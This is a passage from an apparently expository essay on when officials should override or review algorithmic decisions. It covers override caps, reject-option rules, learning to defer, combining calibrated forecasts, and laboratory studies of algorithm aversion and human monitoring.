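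Judges still need extra information to decide whom to release. If the algorithm is calibrated and its designers chose the same valuation, it recommends detention only for people whose risk is above 80%, so fewer than 20% of random releases from that group would be right. The calculation also means that a single success rate for all of a judge's overrides is a poor measure of the overrides' value.

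### Limits on the permission to override

One way to raise the success rate is to permit only overrides based on facts that the algorithm doesn't have. In the example of the 100 disagreements, this would remove the 80 in which the expert just weighed the recorded facts differently. According to Grove and Meehl, life insurers have gone further. They use the facts that the examining physician reports, but if her recommendation conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, they follow the actuarial finding.

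The restriction works less well when the algorithm is outdated or badly built. An official may then be right to distrust how it uses the recorded facts, even though no individual case contains anything new. A complaint about the algorithm seems a better remedy than hundreds of separate overrides, provided that somebody will act on it. The permission also needs a standard for which facts count, because it is easy to find a new fact about almost anyone. A reasonable start would be to require, as in the broken-leg case, that other people can verify the fact and that there is little dispute about what it implies.

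Requiring a written reason makes it possible to apply such a standard. Reasons can also help improve the algorithm, because an override that recurs for the same good reason suggests that a variable is missing. Grove and Meehl suggest adding to a formula the kinds of data that clinicians say they used in cases where they beat it. If caseworkers keep overruling a score because a family has just lost its home, and they are usually right, the score should probably include housing.

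Following Meehl's reply means keeping score of each person's overrides, but a reliable score takes many overrides. Someone with no skill, whose overrides are right half the time by luck, has about a 25% chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right, and about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 out of 100 right. Officials who save their overrides for real broken legs may need years to reach 100, so it would often make more sense to pool scores by type of reason than by person. Selective labels also make scoring harder, because nobody finds out whether a judge was right to detain someone against the algorithm's advice.

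### A budget of overrides

An office could also cap the number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how a sensible official would use a limited number. In their model, a caseworker in homeless services has one place to give out in each period and two households that want it. The default policy gives the place to the worse-off household. The caseworker can override the default when the other household would benefit more, but she has only *K* overrides for *T* periods. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit. It is zero when the worse-off household would benefit more, which happens half the time in the model.

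Her best policy is a threshold that depends on how much time and how many overrides she has left. Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the total welfare she can expect with *τ* periods and *k* overrides remaining. She should override now only if the gain is at least

*V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

which is what the override would be worth if she kept it. With two periods and one override, this is just the average gain she can expect in the second period.

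Suppose the gain is zero in half of all periods and 10 in the rest. Tomorrow's expected gain is 5, so the caseworker should use her override today if she sees a 10. Now suppose the gain is zero half the time, 1 in 45% of periods and 100 in the remaining 5%. Tomorrow's expected gain is 5.45, so she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait for a 100, although it probably won't come. Multiplying every gain by ten changes neither answer, because the threshold also rises tenfold. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of distributions, how often she should override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their scale. She should be more patient when a few cases offer very large gains. In one set of their two-period calculations, making extreme gains more common lowered the chance of an override in the first period from about 32% to 20%.

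The caseworker in the model would do best with unlimited overrides, because she sees every gain exactly and never makes a mistake. The model therefore gives no reason to think that a cap improves decisions. Pokharel and colleagues treat the limit as a practical constraint, caused by scarce places and supervisors' scrutiny, and don't propose it as a safeguard.

A cap on overrides could work as a safeguard only if people make mistakes but have some idea which of their overrides are best. Suppose an official would overrule 100 cases and be right in 40, for a net loss of 20 correct decisions. If she is right in 20 of the 30 she feels surest about, a cap of 30 turns that loss into a gain of 10. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, she will be right in about 12 of the 30, and the cap only reduces the loss to 6, so a ban would be better. The weak link between clinicians' confidence and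 their accuracy is a reason to doubt that caps would work well.

Hard caps also create arbitrary differences between cases. In the last period of the model, an unused override has no value, so a caseworker who still has one should use it for even the smallest gain. A colleague who had used all their overrides by the spring would have to turn away a household with far more to gain.

Pokharel and colleagues compare their model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there had no algorithm to overrule, so the researchers fitted a small decision tree to the placements, treated it as the default, and counted departures from it as overrides. When about four more people than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of a caseworker moving a household down from transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of any override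 were 24% higher on Mondays than in the middle of the week. The vacancy result is consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but also with their simply responding to vacancies. The Monday pattern could come from a different mix of households after the weekend. The records don't measure what any household gained, and the caseworkers had no fixed quota, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a quota would help.

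### Goods that the score leaves out

In the model, the default always identifies the worse-off household correctly. The caseworker overrides it because she wants the place to do the most good. An auditor would count every override as an error if the measure were how often places went to the neediest, but as an improvement if it were total welfare.

Recht's main objection to mechanical decisions is that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that an actuarial evaluation doesn't capture. He also argues that people should be careful about removing discretion that protects them. Overrides that are right half the time or less might still be worthwhile if they provide one of these benefits.

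Some goods can be accounted for by improving the score. For example, a judge may release a mother because her children would otherwise go into care. A court could record whether defendants have children at home and include the harm to those children in the penalty for detention. Recht's derivation still holds with these new groups and penalties, and the best policy is again a statistical one, so the complaint was about the choice of score.

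The score *S*(*p*, *y*) can't include other goods, because it depends only on the prediction and the outcome. A defendant's interest in having someone listen to him before deciding, for example, depends on neither. But we can calculate how much such a good would have to be worth to justify overrides. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad and each override brings a further benefit *v*, measured as a fraction of the harm of one wrong decision. Overrides then do good on balance if the share that are right exceeds (1 − *v*) / 2. If *v* is 0.2, more than 40% of overrides must be right. The random overrides in the earlier example were right 20% of the time, so *v* would have to be more than 0.6 to justify them.

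Few judges would put a number on *v*, and any number they gave would be open to dispute. But an inconsistent judge can appeal to unrecorded goods as easily as a merciful one, and their success rates may look the same. Meehl's demand therefore still applies in a weaker form. Someone who defends overrides on these grounds should be able to name the good and give some evidence that the overrides achieve it.

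Recht also worries about harms that build up over many cases. Practitioners who routinely defer to software may lose their expertise, and they may become complacent because following rules is drudgery. He gives no figures, but the worry applies to every limit on overriding described above, because an official who overrules the algorithm twice a year gets little practice at noticing exceptions like the broken leg.

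## Theory: which uncertain cases deserve a check

People override an algorithm when they notice something about a case, but a required check needs a rule that selects cases before anyone has looked at them. The usual proposal is to select the cases where the algorithm is least certain. Engineers who built pattern-recognition machines in the 1950s faced the same problem, because they had to decide when a machine should guess at a smudged digit and when it should leave the digit to a clerk. Their solution is a good starting point, although it doesn't take the clerk into account.

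### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should give no answer, and his *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) became the standard reference. If a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer a penalty of 1, and no answer a penalty of *c*, then the expected penalty for giving the most probable answer is the chance that it is wrong. The machine should therefore withhold an answer whenever that chance is greater than *c*.

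*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to a yes-or-no question, with *c*, the penalty for withholding, set at 0.2. The machine should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no if it is below 20%, and withhold in between. The machine doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. If *c* is 0.5 or more, withholding is never better than answering, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

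The rule also works when some mistakes are worse than others. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give a general version in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, in which the machine withholds its answer if every possible answer has a higher expected loss than withholding. In the bail calculation, suppose the loss is 1 for a failed release, 4 for needless detention and 0.5 for postponing the decision. If *p* is the risk of failure, the expected loss is *p* for release and 4(1 − *p*) for detention. Both exceed 0.5 when *p* is between 50% and 87.5%. The court should therefore postpone the decision for a defendant with an 80% risk, where release and detention have equal expected losses, but not for one with a 45% risk. The outcome is more uncertain at 45%, but releasing that defendant has a lower expected loss than postponing.

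Many offices can't put a price on withholding, because an hour of an official's time and a wrongly refused benefit have no common unit. Franc and colleagues study two alternatives. An office can set the error rate it will tolerate among the cases the algorithm decides, and let it decide as many as possible. Or it can set the share of cases that the algorithm must decide, and make the error rate among them as low as possible. The best policy has the same form either way, which is to rank cases by expected loss and withhold those above a cut-off. (Cases exactly on the cut-off may have to go by lot.)

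The harm from withholding a decision can also differ between cases, as the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. A week's delay may hardly matter for a tax refund, but a defendant who waits in jail for a decision loses a week of freedom.

### From withholding to referral

When an algorithm withholds a decision in a court or a tax office, somebody else has to make it and may get it wrong. The full cost of withholding therefore includes the reviewer's mistakes as well as the price of the review. An algorithm should refer a case when

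algorithm's expected loss > reviewer's expected loss + cost of review

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, a review adds a loss of 5, and the reviewer errs 15% of the time. Referring a case then has an expected loss of 15 + 5 = 20. If the algorithm is 97% confident and its confidence is accurate, letting it decide has an expected loss of 3, so it should decide. At 70% confidence the expected loss is 30, so it should refer the case. The two options are equal at 80% confidence. An office that applied Chow's rule and counted only the loss from the review itself would refer every case below 95% confidence, and its referrals between 80% and 95% would increase the expected loss.

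This calculation must use the reviewer's error rate on the cases she would actually receive, because cases that are hard for an algorithm are often hard for people too. If she errs on 35% of the 70% cases, the total for referral is 35 + 5 = 40, compared with 30 for the algorithm, so the algorithm should decide even though it will be wrong 30% of the time. An office could easily miss this if it tested her on randomly chosen files. A reviewer who errs on 35% of the hardest tenth of files and 13% of the rest has an overall error rate of about 15%, which would make her look good enough to take the hard ones.

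An investigation may be worthwhile even when a second opinion isn't. Suppose the office can spend 15 to obtain new facts that reduce the error rate on these hard cases to 5%. The total cost is then 5 for errors plus 15 for the investigation, or 20, compared with 30 for the algorithm and 40 for the reviewer. Uncertainty therefore justifies a check only if the check adds enough information or skill to cover its cost.

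### What an investigation is worth

New information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Suppose an algorithm estimates a 70% probability that a benefit claim is genuine, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so the office would pay the claim. Writing to the applicant's employer would leave the office either 80% or 60% sure, with equal probability. The letter is worth nothing in this case because the office would pay either way and would still be wrong 30% of the time, the average of 20% and 40%.

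A home visit might have a two-in-three chance of leaving the office 95% sure that the claim is genuine, and a one-in-three chance of leaving it only 20% sure. The office would refuse the claim if it were only 20% sure, so the visit could change the outcome. The visit would cut the error rate from 30% to 10% (two thirds of 5% plus one third of 20%). If an error costs 100, the visit is worth paying for at any price below 20.

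The value of information also depends on who receives it. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, 2026) study a system that chooses who will decide and what extra information to give them, before anyone has seen that information. For a given person, a source is better than no extra information exactly when it reduces expected loss by more than its fee. The best choice is the person with the lowest expected loss plus fees when each person is given the source that is best for them.

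Giving reviewers more information can reverse their ranking. Suppose a senior reviewer costs 10 and errs in 18% of cases, or 16% if she also has the applicant's medical file. A junior reviewer costs 5 and errs in 30% of cases, or 10% with the file, perhaps because he used to be a nurse. The file costs 5, and each error costs 100. Without the file, the senior reviewer is the better choice, with an expected total cost of 28 against the junior reviewer's 35. With the file, her total rises to 31 and his falls to 20, which makes the junior reviewer with the file the best choice.

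### Kinds of uncertainty

An algorithm can be 70% confident for several reasons, and they call for different checks. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the methods that followed Chow's, distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, the recorded facts are not enough for the algorithm to determine the right answer. A novel case is too different from the data the algorithm was trained on.

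Some cases are ambiguous because people with the same record turn out differently. About a third of Burgess's men with ten points violated parole, and the score couldn't show which ones. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training data won't help here, and that the ambiguity can be seen as a result of missing facts. The useful check is to look for one of those facts, such as whether the man has a home to go to. If nobody can find one in time, a second reading of the file will add expense and perhaps noise.

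Other cases are ambiguous because the algorithm has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. In these cases the file already contains the information needed, so a skilled reader can improve on the algorithm's prediction without new facts.

Sometimes the algorithm has data on only a few similar cases. If three of ten similar defendants missed court, the estimated risk is 30%, the same as if 300 of 1,000 had. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60% with ten cases, and from about 27% to 33% with 1,000. A person who has dealt with many such defendants elsewhere may know something useful about the group with only ten cases. The office could also search older records or ask a neighbouring court for its data, which would improve every later forecast for that group.

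A case may also be unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list several possible reasons: no training set covers every situation, somebody may have built the case to mislead the algorithm, a sensor may be broken, or the population may have changed. Looking for low confidence is a poor way to find such cases. A decision tree, for example, learns what separates one class from another but has no information about how common each type of case was, so it may classify a very strange case with great confidence. A separate filter is needed to compare each new case with the training data before the algorithm runs. A reviewer who receives a case from this filter should first ask whether the algorithm applies to it. If the filter stops hundreds of similar cases, the population has probably changed, and the office needs to update the algorithm.

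Doubtful inputs need the simplest check, which is to verify the entry. If a clerk has typed the wrong date of birth, a reviewer who reads the same form will make the same mistake as the algorithm. Verification is most urgent when the doubtful entry affects the result. Hendrickx and colleagues describe testing this by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether the prediction changes. If a defendant would get the same recommendation at 22 and at 23, the court needn't delay the case to find out which age is correct.

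Errors in old records are harder to deal with. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong labels in the training data among the main causes of uncertainty. If an office recorded some honest claims as fraudulent years ago, checking today's claim form won't reveal those errors.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can often build several models with the same overall accuracy that give different answers for particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases could disagree about as many as 400, if they were never wrong about the same case.

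When two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right exactly half the time, however confident either model is. One of them must be right in each disagreement, and because they give the same answers in all other cases, their overall accuracy can only be equal if each is right equally often when they disagree.

These cases are therefore good candidates for referral. In the earlier example, a reviewer who erred 35% of the time had an expected loss of 40, compared with 30 for an algorithm with 70% confidence. If a second, equally accurate model disagrees with the first, the first model's expected loss averages 50, and the same reviewer becomes the better choice, provided that she still errs only 35% of the time in such cases. Another argument for referral is fairness, because if an applicant would have received the benefit under an equally good model, the refusal depends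 on a choice that a developer may have made for no particular reason.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe many systems that withhold an answer when the models in a group disagree. Disagreement is a less useful signal for novel cases, because models that learned from the same records may all be wrong in the same way about a type of person missing from those records.

### Telling ambiguous cases from novel ones

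Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues separate ambiguous cases from novel ones with conformal prediction, a technique that produces a set of plausible answers. For each of two possible answers, the algorithm calculates how strange the case would look beside past cases if that answer were true. It rules out the answer if no more than, say, 5% of cases look at least as strange. If one answer remains, the algorithm gives it. If both remain, the case is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel.

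In the long run, the true answer is missing from the set in about 5% of cases. This holds for any underlying model as long as the order of the cases doesn't matter, which rules out a population that is changing over time. The guarantee covers all cases together, so the error rate among those that the algorithm decides may be higher. For example, out of 1,000 cases, 600 might get one answer and 400 both. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all of the roughly 50 errors must be among the 600, an error rate of about 8.3%. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers got this rate wrong.

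An empty set doesn't always mean that a case is novel, either. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that with one common measure of strangeness, an empty set usually indicates an ambiguous case, while with two others it usually indicates that the model is extremely confident. They refer the case to a person under the first measure and accept the model's answer under the other two, so an office would have to know which measure its software used.

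### Learning to defer

The referral condition requires an estimate of how well the reviewer would do on each case. Learning to defer is a family of methods for estimating this from data. Bary and colleagues trace it to work by David Madras and others in 2018. Developers collect past cases with the recorded facts, the true outcome and the expert's answer. They train a referral rule to send each case to the model or the expert, whichever has the lower expected loss. Some methods train the model at the same time, so that it can concentrate on cases the expert finds difficult.

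If the only aim is to be right as often as possible, the ideal rule refers a case to a person when that person's chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives content moderation as an example of delegation in use, where a model removes obviously prohibited posts and people decide the ambiguous ones. In a related approach, breast-screening trials have used a model's score to decide how many radiologists should read a scan.

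Standard methods for training a referral rule need every expert's answer on every training case, so an office with 10,000 old files and five reviewers would need 50,000 reviews before it could begin. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce the number of reviews by asking at most one expert about each case, and asking mainly when the referral rules still under consideration disagree. They matched the accuracy of full training with less than 40% of the queries. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that at least one expert gets each case right, which seems optimistic for the hardest cases in a small office.

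Staff changes also cause problems, because the rule is fitted to the habits of particular people. Bary and colleagues avoid retraining it. They use conformal prediction to find the plausible answers, then send the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart. A dermatologist who is mediocre overall might still be the best at distinguishing two similar kinds of mole. On a set of skin images, their method used 840 answers from each expert, while the usual methods used 8,000, and it was more accurate with two of the three models they tried. But the experts were simulated, with accuracies between 14% and 80%, and real dermatologists may not differ in ways that suit the method so well.

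In bail and lending, selective labels also leave a gap in the training data. The data don't show what people who were jailed or refused a loan would have done otherwise, so developers can't tell how often the expert was right to jail or refuse them.

Nalisnick and colleagues also identify a limit that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Suppose 100 files look identical to the algorithm, which is right about 80% of them. In 20 of the files, the official knows a decisive fact and is always right. In the other 80, she is right 70% of the time. Her average is 76%, so the best referral rule is to send her none. If she could choose the 20 herself and leave the rest to the algorithm, together they would be right about 84 of the 100, assuming the algorithm's mistakes are spread evenly.

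These 20 files are broken-leg cases, and no one can tell from the recorded data that they need a person. Required checks therefore can't fully replace discretion. Someone who knows a relevant fact that the data leave out has to be able to raise it, even when the algorithm assigns high confidence to its decision and hasn't referred the case.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

It might seem simpler to ask both the algorithm and the official how sure they are, and then follow whoever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can go wrong even if both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose an algorithm and an official each estimate the chance that a tax return contains an error, for the same 200 returns:

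| Algorithm's estimate | Official's estimate | Returns | Returns with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

Both are calibrated. Each gives 100 returns a 90% chance of containing an error, and 90 of them do, and gives another 100 a 40% chance, of which 40 do. Working alone, each would classify 150 returns correctly. They disagree on 20 returns, where one says 90% and the other says 40%. The one who says 90% is more confident, because 40% amounts to only 60% confidence that the return is fine, but all 20 returns are fine. Following the more confident party therefore gets only 140 right, fewer than either gets alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 65% for those returns and leads to the same 20 mistakes.

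A rule that judged every disputed return to be fine would get 160 right. But in another tax office, all the disputed returns might contain errors, and the same rule would do badly. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If such a rule is never to do worse than the less accurate party in any setting, it must in effect always follow the same party, except when the other party is completely certain.

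Even 95% confidence isn't enough, because a calibrated forecaster who is right in 95% of all such cases may be right much less often in those where the other party disagrees. Disagreement makes no difference when a calibrated forecaster is 100% confident, since those forecasts are always right. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party normally decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes, which is close to Grove and Meehl's advice to allow overrides in clear broken-leg cases. But real officials can be certain and wrong, so the guarantee that holds for calibrated forecasters doesn't extend to them.

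The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues describe two conditions under which combinations can succeed. The first is that the parties' predictions are independent, as when jurors who are each right more than half the time vote independently. The second is having data on how often each party is right when they agree and when they disagree. Learning to defer requires this kind of data. An official who sees only the algorithm's confidence, as in many laboratory experiments, doesn't have it.

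It is hard to make a reviewer's judgement independent of an algorithm's output if both are based on the same file. Nalisnick and colleagues used 28,997 human classifications of photographs to test a method that combines a model's probabilities with a person's answer as if the two were independent. The method counted the same evidence twice, and the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined predictions. In a second test, with skin images, the model used the picture, while a simulated person used only the patient's age, sex and the position of the mole. This time the best-calibrated model did produce the best combined predictions. This suggests that a reviewer with different information is easier to combine with an algorithm than one who repeats its work.

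### Poor calibration, overload and delay

All these rules rely on estimates, and an algorithm's stated confidence may be wrong. Hendrickx and colleagues say that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. A single cut-off also assumes that the scores are equally reliable for every type of case. If an algorithm's stated confidence is 97% for self-employed applicants but it is right only 75% of the time, its expected loss for them is 25 instead of 3, and the office in the earlier example should refer them all. Separate cut-offs for different groups can help if there is enough data on each group. If an office instead refers a fixed share of cases, the scores only have to rank the cases correctly.

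Reviewers may also make more mistakes as their workload grows. In the earlier example, referring a 70% case saves 10 if the reviewer errs 15% of the time. If extra referrals leave her so rushed that she errs 28% of the time, each one costs 33, which is 3 more than leaving the case to the algorithm. The office would then do better to refer fewer cases, choosing those where review is likely to help most. If the algorithm has a 50% chance of error on a case and the reviewer has a 45% chance, a review that costs 5 gains nothing. If those chances are 30% and 10%, the same review gains 15, even though the algorithm is more certain about the case.

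People whose cases go to review usually have to wait, and the waiting may fall mainly on certain groups. An algorithm's predictions will tend to be less certain for recent immigrants or young people if it has few records of people like them. Suppose it refers 20% of one group and 5% of another, and a review takes ten days. The average delay is two days for the first group and half a day for the second, even if reviewers treat everybody equally well. An office that counts only its own staff costs will miss this harm. It could take the delay into account when deciding which cases to refer, speed up the reviews, or pay a benefit provisionally while it checks the claim. Raising the cut-off for referral for the first group would shorten its delays but leave more of the algorithm's mistakes about that group uncorrected.

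### Confident errors and random audits

If people review only the cases where the algorithm is uncertain, they miss the errors it makes with confidence. There may be many of these even if the algorithm is well calibrated. Out of 10,000 cases, it might be 97% confident about 9,000 and 70% confident about the other 1,000. It would then make about 270 errors in the confident group and 300 in the uncertain one, so nearly half the errors would go unreviewed. If the algorithm is overconfident, it could make many more confident errors, and reviewing the uncertain cases would not reveal them.

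The obvious remedy is to audit a random sample of the confident cases, much as German law requires random checks of tax returns. The sample doesn't have to be large. If a fault affects 1% of confident cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Estimating the error rate precisely would require a larger sample.

Auditors need better evidence than the algorithm had. Suppose the reviewer who errs 15% of the time reads 100 files that the algorithm decided with confidence, three of them wrongly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's. She would object to about 17 decisions and be right about only two or three. If the office changed all 17, it would make far more mistakes than the algorithm did. An audit should therefore involve a proper investigation or wait until the true outcome is known. It works best if the auditor reaches a conclusion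 before seeing the algorithm's answer.

Such audits are valuable for what they reveal about the algorithm, even though most of the individual decisions they examine are correct. If a thorough audit costs 30 per file and an error costs 100, auditing 300 files costs as much as 90 errors. A fault that causes wrong decisions in 1% of the 9,000 confident cases produces 90 errors every year, so an audit that led to its repair would cover its cost within a year.

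## Laboratory experiments on using and overruling advice

The calculations in the last two sections treat a person's error rate as known, but in practice it depends on what the person does after seeing an algorithm's answer. Researchers can observe this in laboratory experiments, though not in the contests that Meehl collected. In a typical experiment, participants predict the outcomes of real cases, with a statistical model available to help. The researchers already know the outcomes and pay participants more for more accurate predictions.

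### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school. They read facts about real students, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted the percentile of each student's performance in the class. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same facts.

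Most participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the true results beside the model's forecasts, their own forecasts, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten further cases. A forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

In the studies that used this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same thing happened in a task about airline traffic, where the participants' forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts during practice, 83% saw the model do better. Even the people in this group chose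 the model less often than those who had never seen it perform, although in one of the studies that difference could have been due to chance.

In another of the studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Watching the model still made them less willing to choose it, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. Control participants in the first study expected the model to come within five percentiles about 47% of the time, but it did so only about 18% of the time. Those who had watched only the model estimated 28%, which was still too high. But seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger errors clearly reduced confidence in the person in only one. Participants who had seen the model perform ended up about equally confident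 in it and in the human forecaster, and most of them chose the human.

Participants in the admissions task also rated people as better than the model at detecting exceptions, which is the usual argument for discretion. They had little basis for this belief, because the model used every fact they could see.

### Letting people adjust the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to make people more willing to use a model they know to be imperfect. They asked 288 people to predict American high-school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. All of them learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76%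 chose it, and when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it.

In a second study, with 816 participants, more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. When people couldn't adjust the model, 47% chose it, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to five or ten percentiles and 68% when the limit was two. On average, people moved the forecasts by less than they were allowed, by five percentiles with a limit of ten and by 1.3 with a limit of two.

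Adjustments did not make the model noticeably more accurate. In the first round of a third study, the researchers assigned people to a method at random. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely. In a second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments, 18.2 for those who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used their own forecasts. These groups may have differed in other ways because people chose which one to join. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustments, and those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors overall.

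A rough calculation from these figures shows why it can still be worth letting people adjust a model. If 32% of people use a fixed model with an average error of 18.2 percentiles, and the rest rely on themselves with an average error of 24.5, the overall average is about 22.5. If 76% use an adjustable model instead, and their adjustments neither help nor hurt, the overall average falls to about 19.7. Adjustments would have to add more than three and a half percentiles to the average error of those using the model before allowing them made the overall result worse than with the fixed model. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, the average would be lower still, at 18.2.

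Discretion was therefore useful in these studies because it made people more willing to use the model at all. That matters in professions whose members can ignore a formula. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists said they used algorithms to make predictions. It matters less in a tax office, where managers can make the software's result the default. Such an office would need another reason to let officials change the result, such as officials having facts that the software doesn't.

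### Preferring an algorithm to a stranger

In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion. The researchers measured the weight people gave to advice as the distance they moved from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

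These findings are compatible, partly because Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, whereas most of the aversion studies compared an algorithm with the participant's own judgement. People tend to give too little weight to advice of any kind, as Logg and colleagues also found. The same person might therefore trust their own judgement most, an algorithm next and a stranger least.

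A supplementary experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,000 participants, fits this ordering. Some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts and others could use another person's. Both groups were told that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't change the forecasts, 46% accepted the algorithm's and 21% accepted the person's. Allowing small adjustments raised these figures to 69% and 41%. People evidently want some control over any outside forecast, not only an algorithm's.

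Experience with an algorithm also affects whether people use it. In the 2015 studies, most people who had no information about the model's performance chose the model, but aversion appeared once they had seen it make mistakes. An official who regularly hears how cases turned out may therefore treat the same algorithm quite differently from one who never does.

### Adding a human monitor

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people accept an algorithm more readily when they can change its answers, and whether they change the right ones. Their experiment had 292 participants, many of them students at a technical university in Zurich, and used the same maths-test task and model as the 2016 studies. Participants predicted the results of 20 students, and before each block of five they chose whether to receive recommendations from the model or from another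 person.

The researchers picked the human recommendations so that they never differed from the model's by more than two percentiles. Participants knew only that both sources were about equally accurate, with average errors of 15 to 20 percentiles. One group had to submit their chosen source's recommendations, while the other group, the monitors, could change each one before submitting it. Participants did not find out during the experiment how accurate any prediction was.

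Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time, while monitors chose it 73% of the time. Monitors were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

This difference is small, at about 3% of the error, and only just statistically significant. But monitors changed 63% of the recommendations, and over all cases they moved the recommendation by an average of about seven percentiles, so their helpful and harmful changes must have nearly cancelled out.

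An organisation might accept slightly worse predictions on average if its monitors caught the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova therefore looked separately at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. Monitors changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. When they intervened, they moved the least accurate recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. The result was the same under other definitions of a large error.

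Monitors changed the algorithm's recommendations as often as the other person's. When they made a change, they moved the algorithm's recommendations slightly less, although the two sets of recommendations were almost identical. Sele and Chugunova interpret this as automation bias. However, the gap was only about 0.9 percentiles, and monitors were just as poor at finding large errors in the human recommendations, so excessive trust in algorithms explains little of their failure to find these errors.

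A better explanation is that the monitors saw the same nine facts as the model and had nothing else to find its errors with. If a student with a weak profile did brilliantly on the test, the model's forecast was badly wrong, but a monitor couldn't tell that from the profile. This would explain why monitors weren't better at spotting large errors than small ones, but not why they were slightly worse. One clue is that they were more reluctant to change very high and very low recommendations, perhaps because a forecast in the middle looks less definite.

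The experiment is therefore good evidence against having someone reread the same file as a form of quality control. It can't show how well a monitor would do with the juvenile record that the judge in New Jersey had. Most participants nevertheless wanted a human check. They were asked how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

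### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and it can test whether these results are typical. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together.

The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around their average. For example, if people working alone average 70 points on a test, people with AI average 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then *g* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5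 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone in each experiment (*g* = −0.23). So AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

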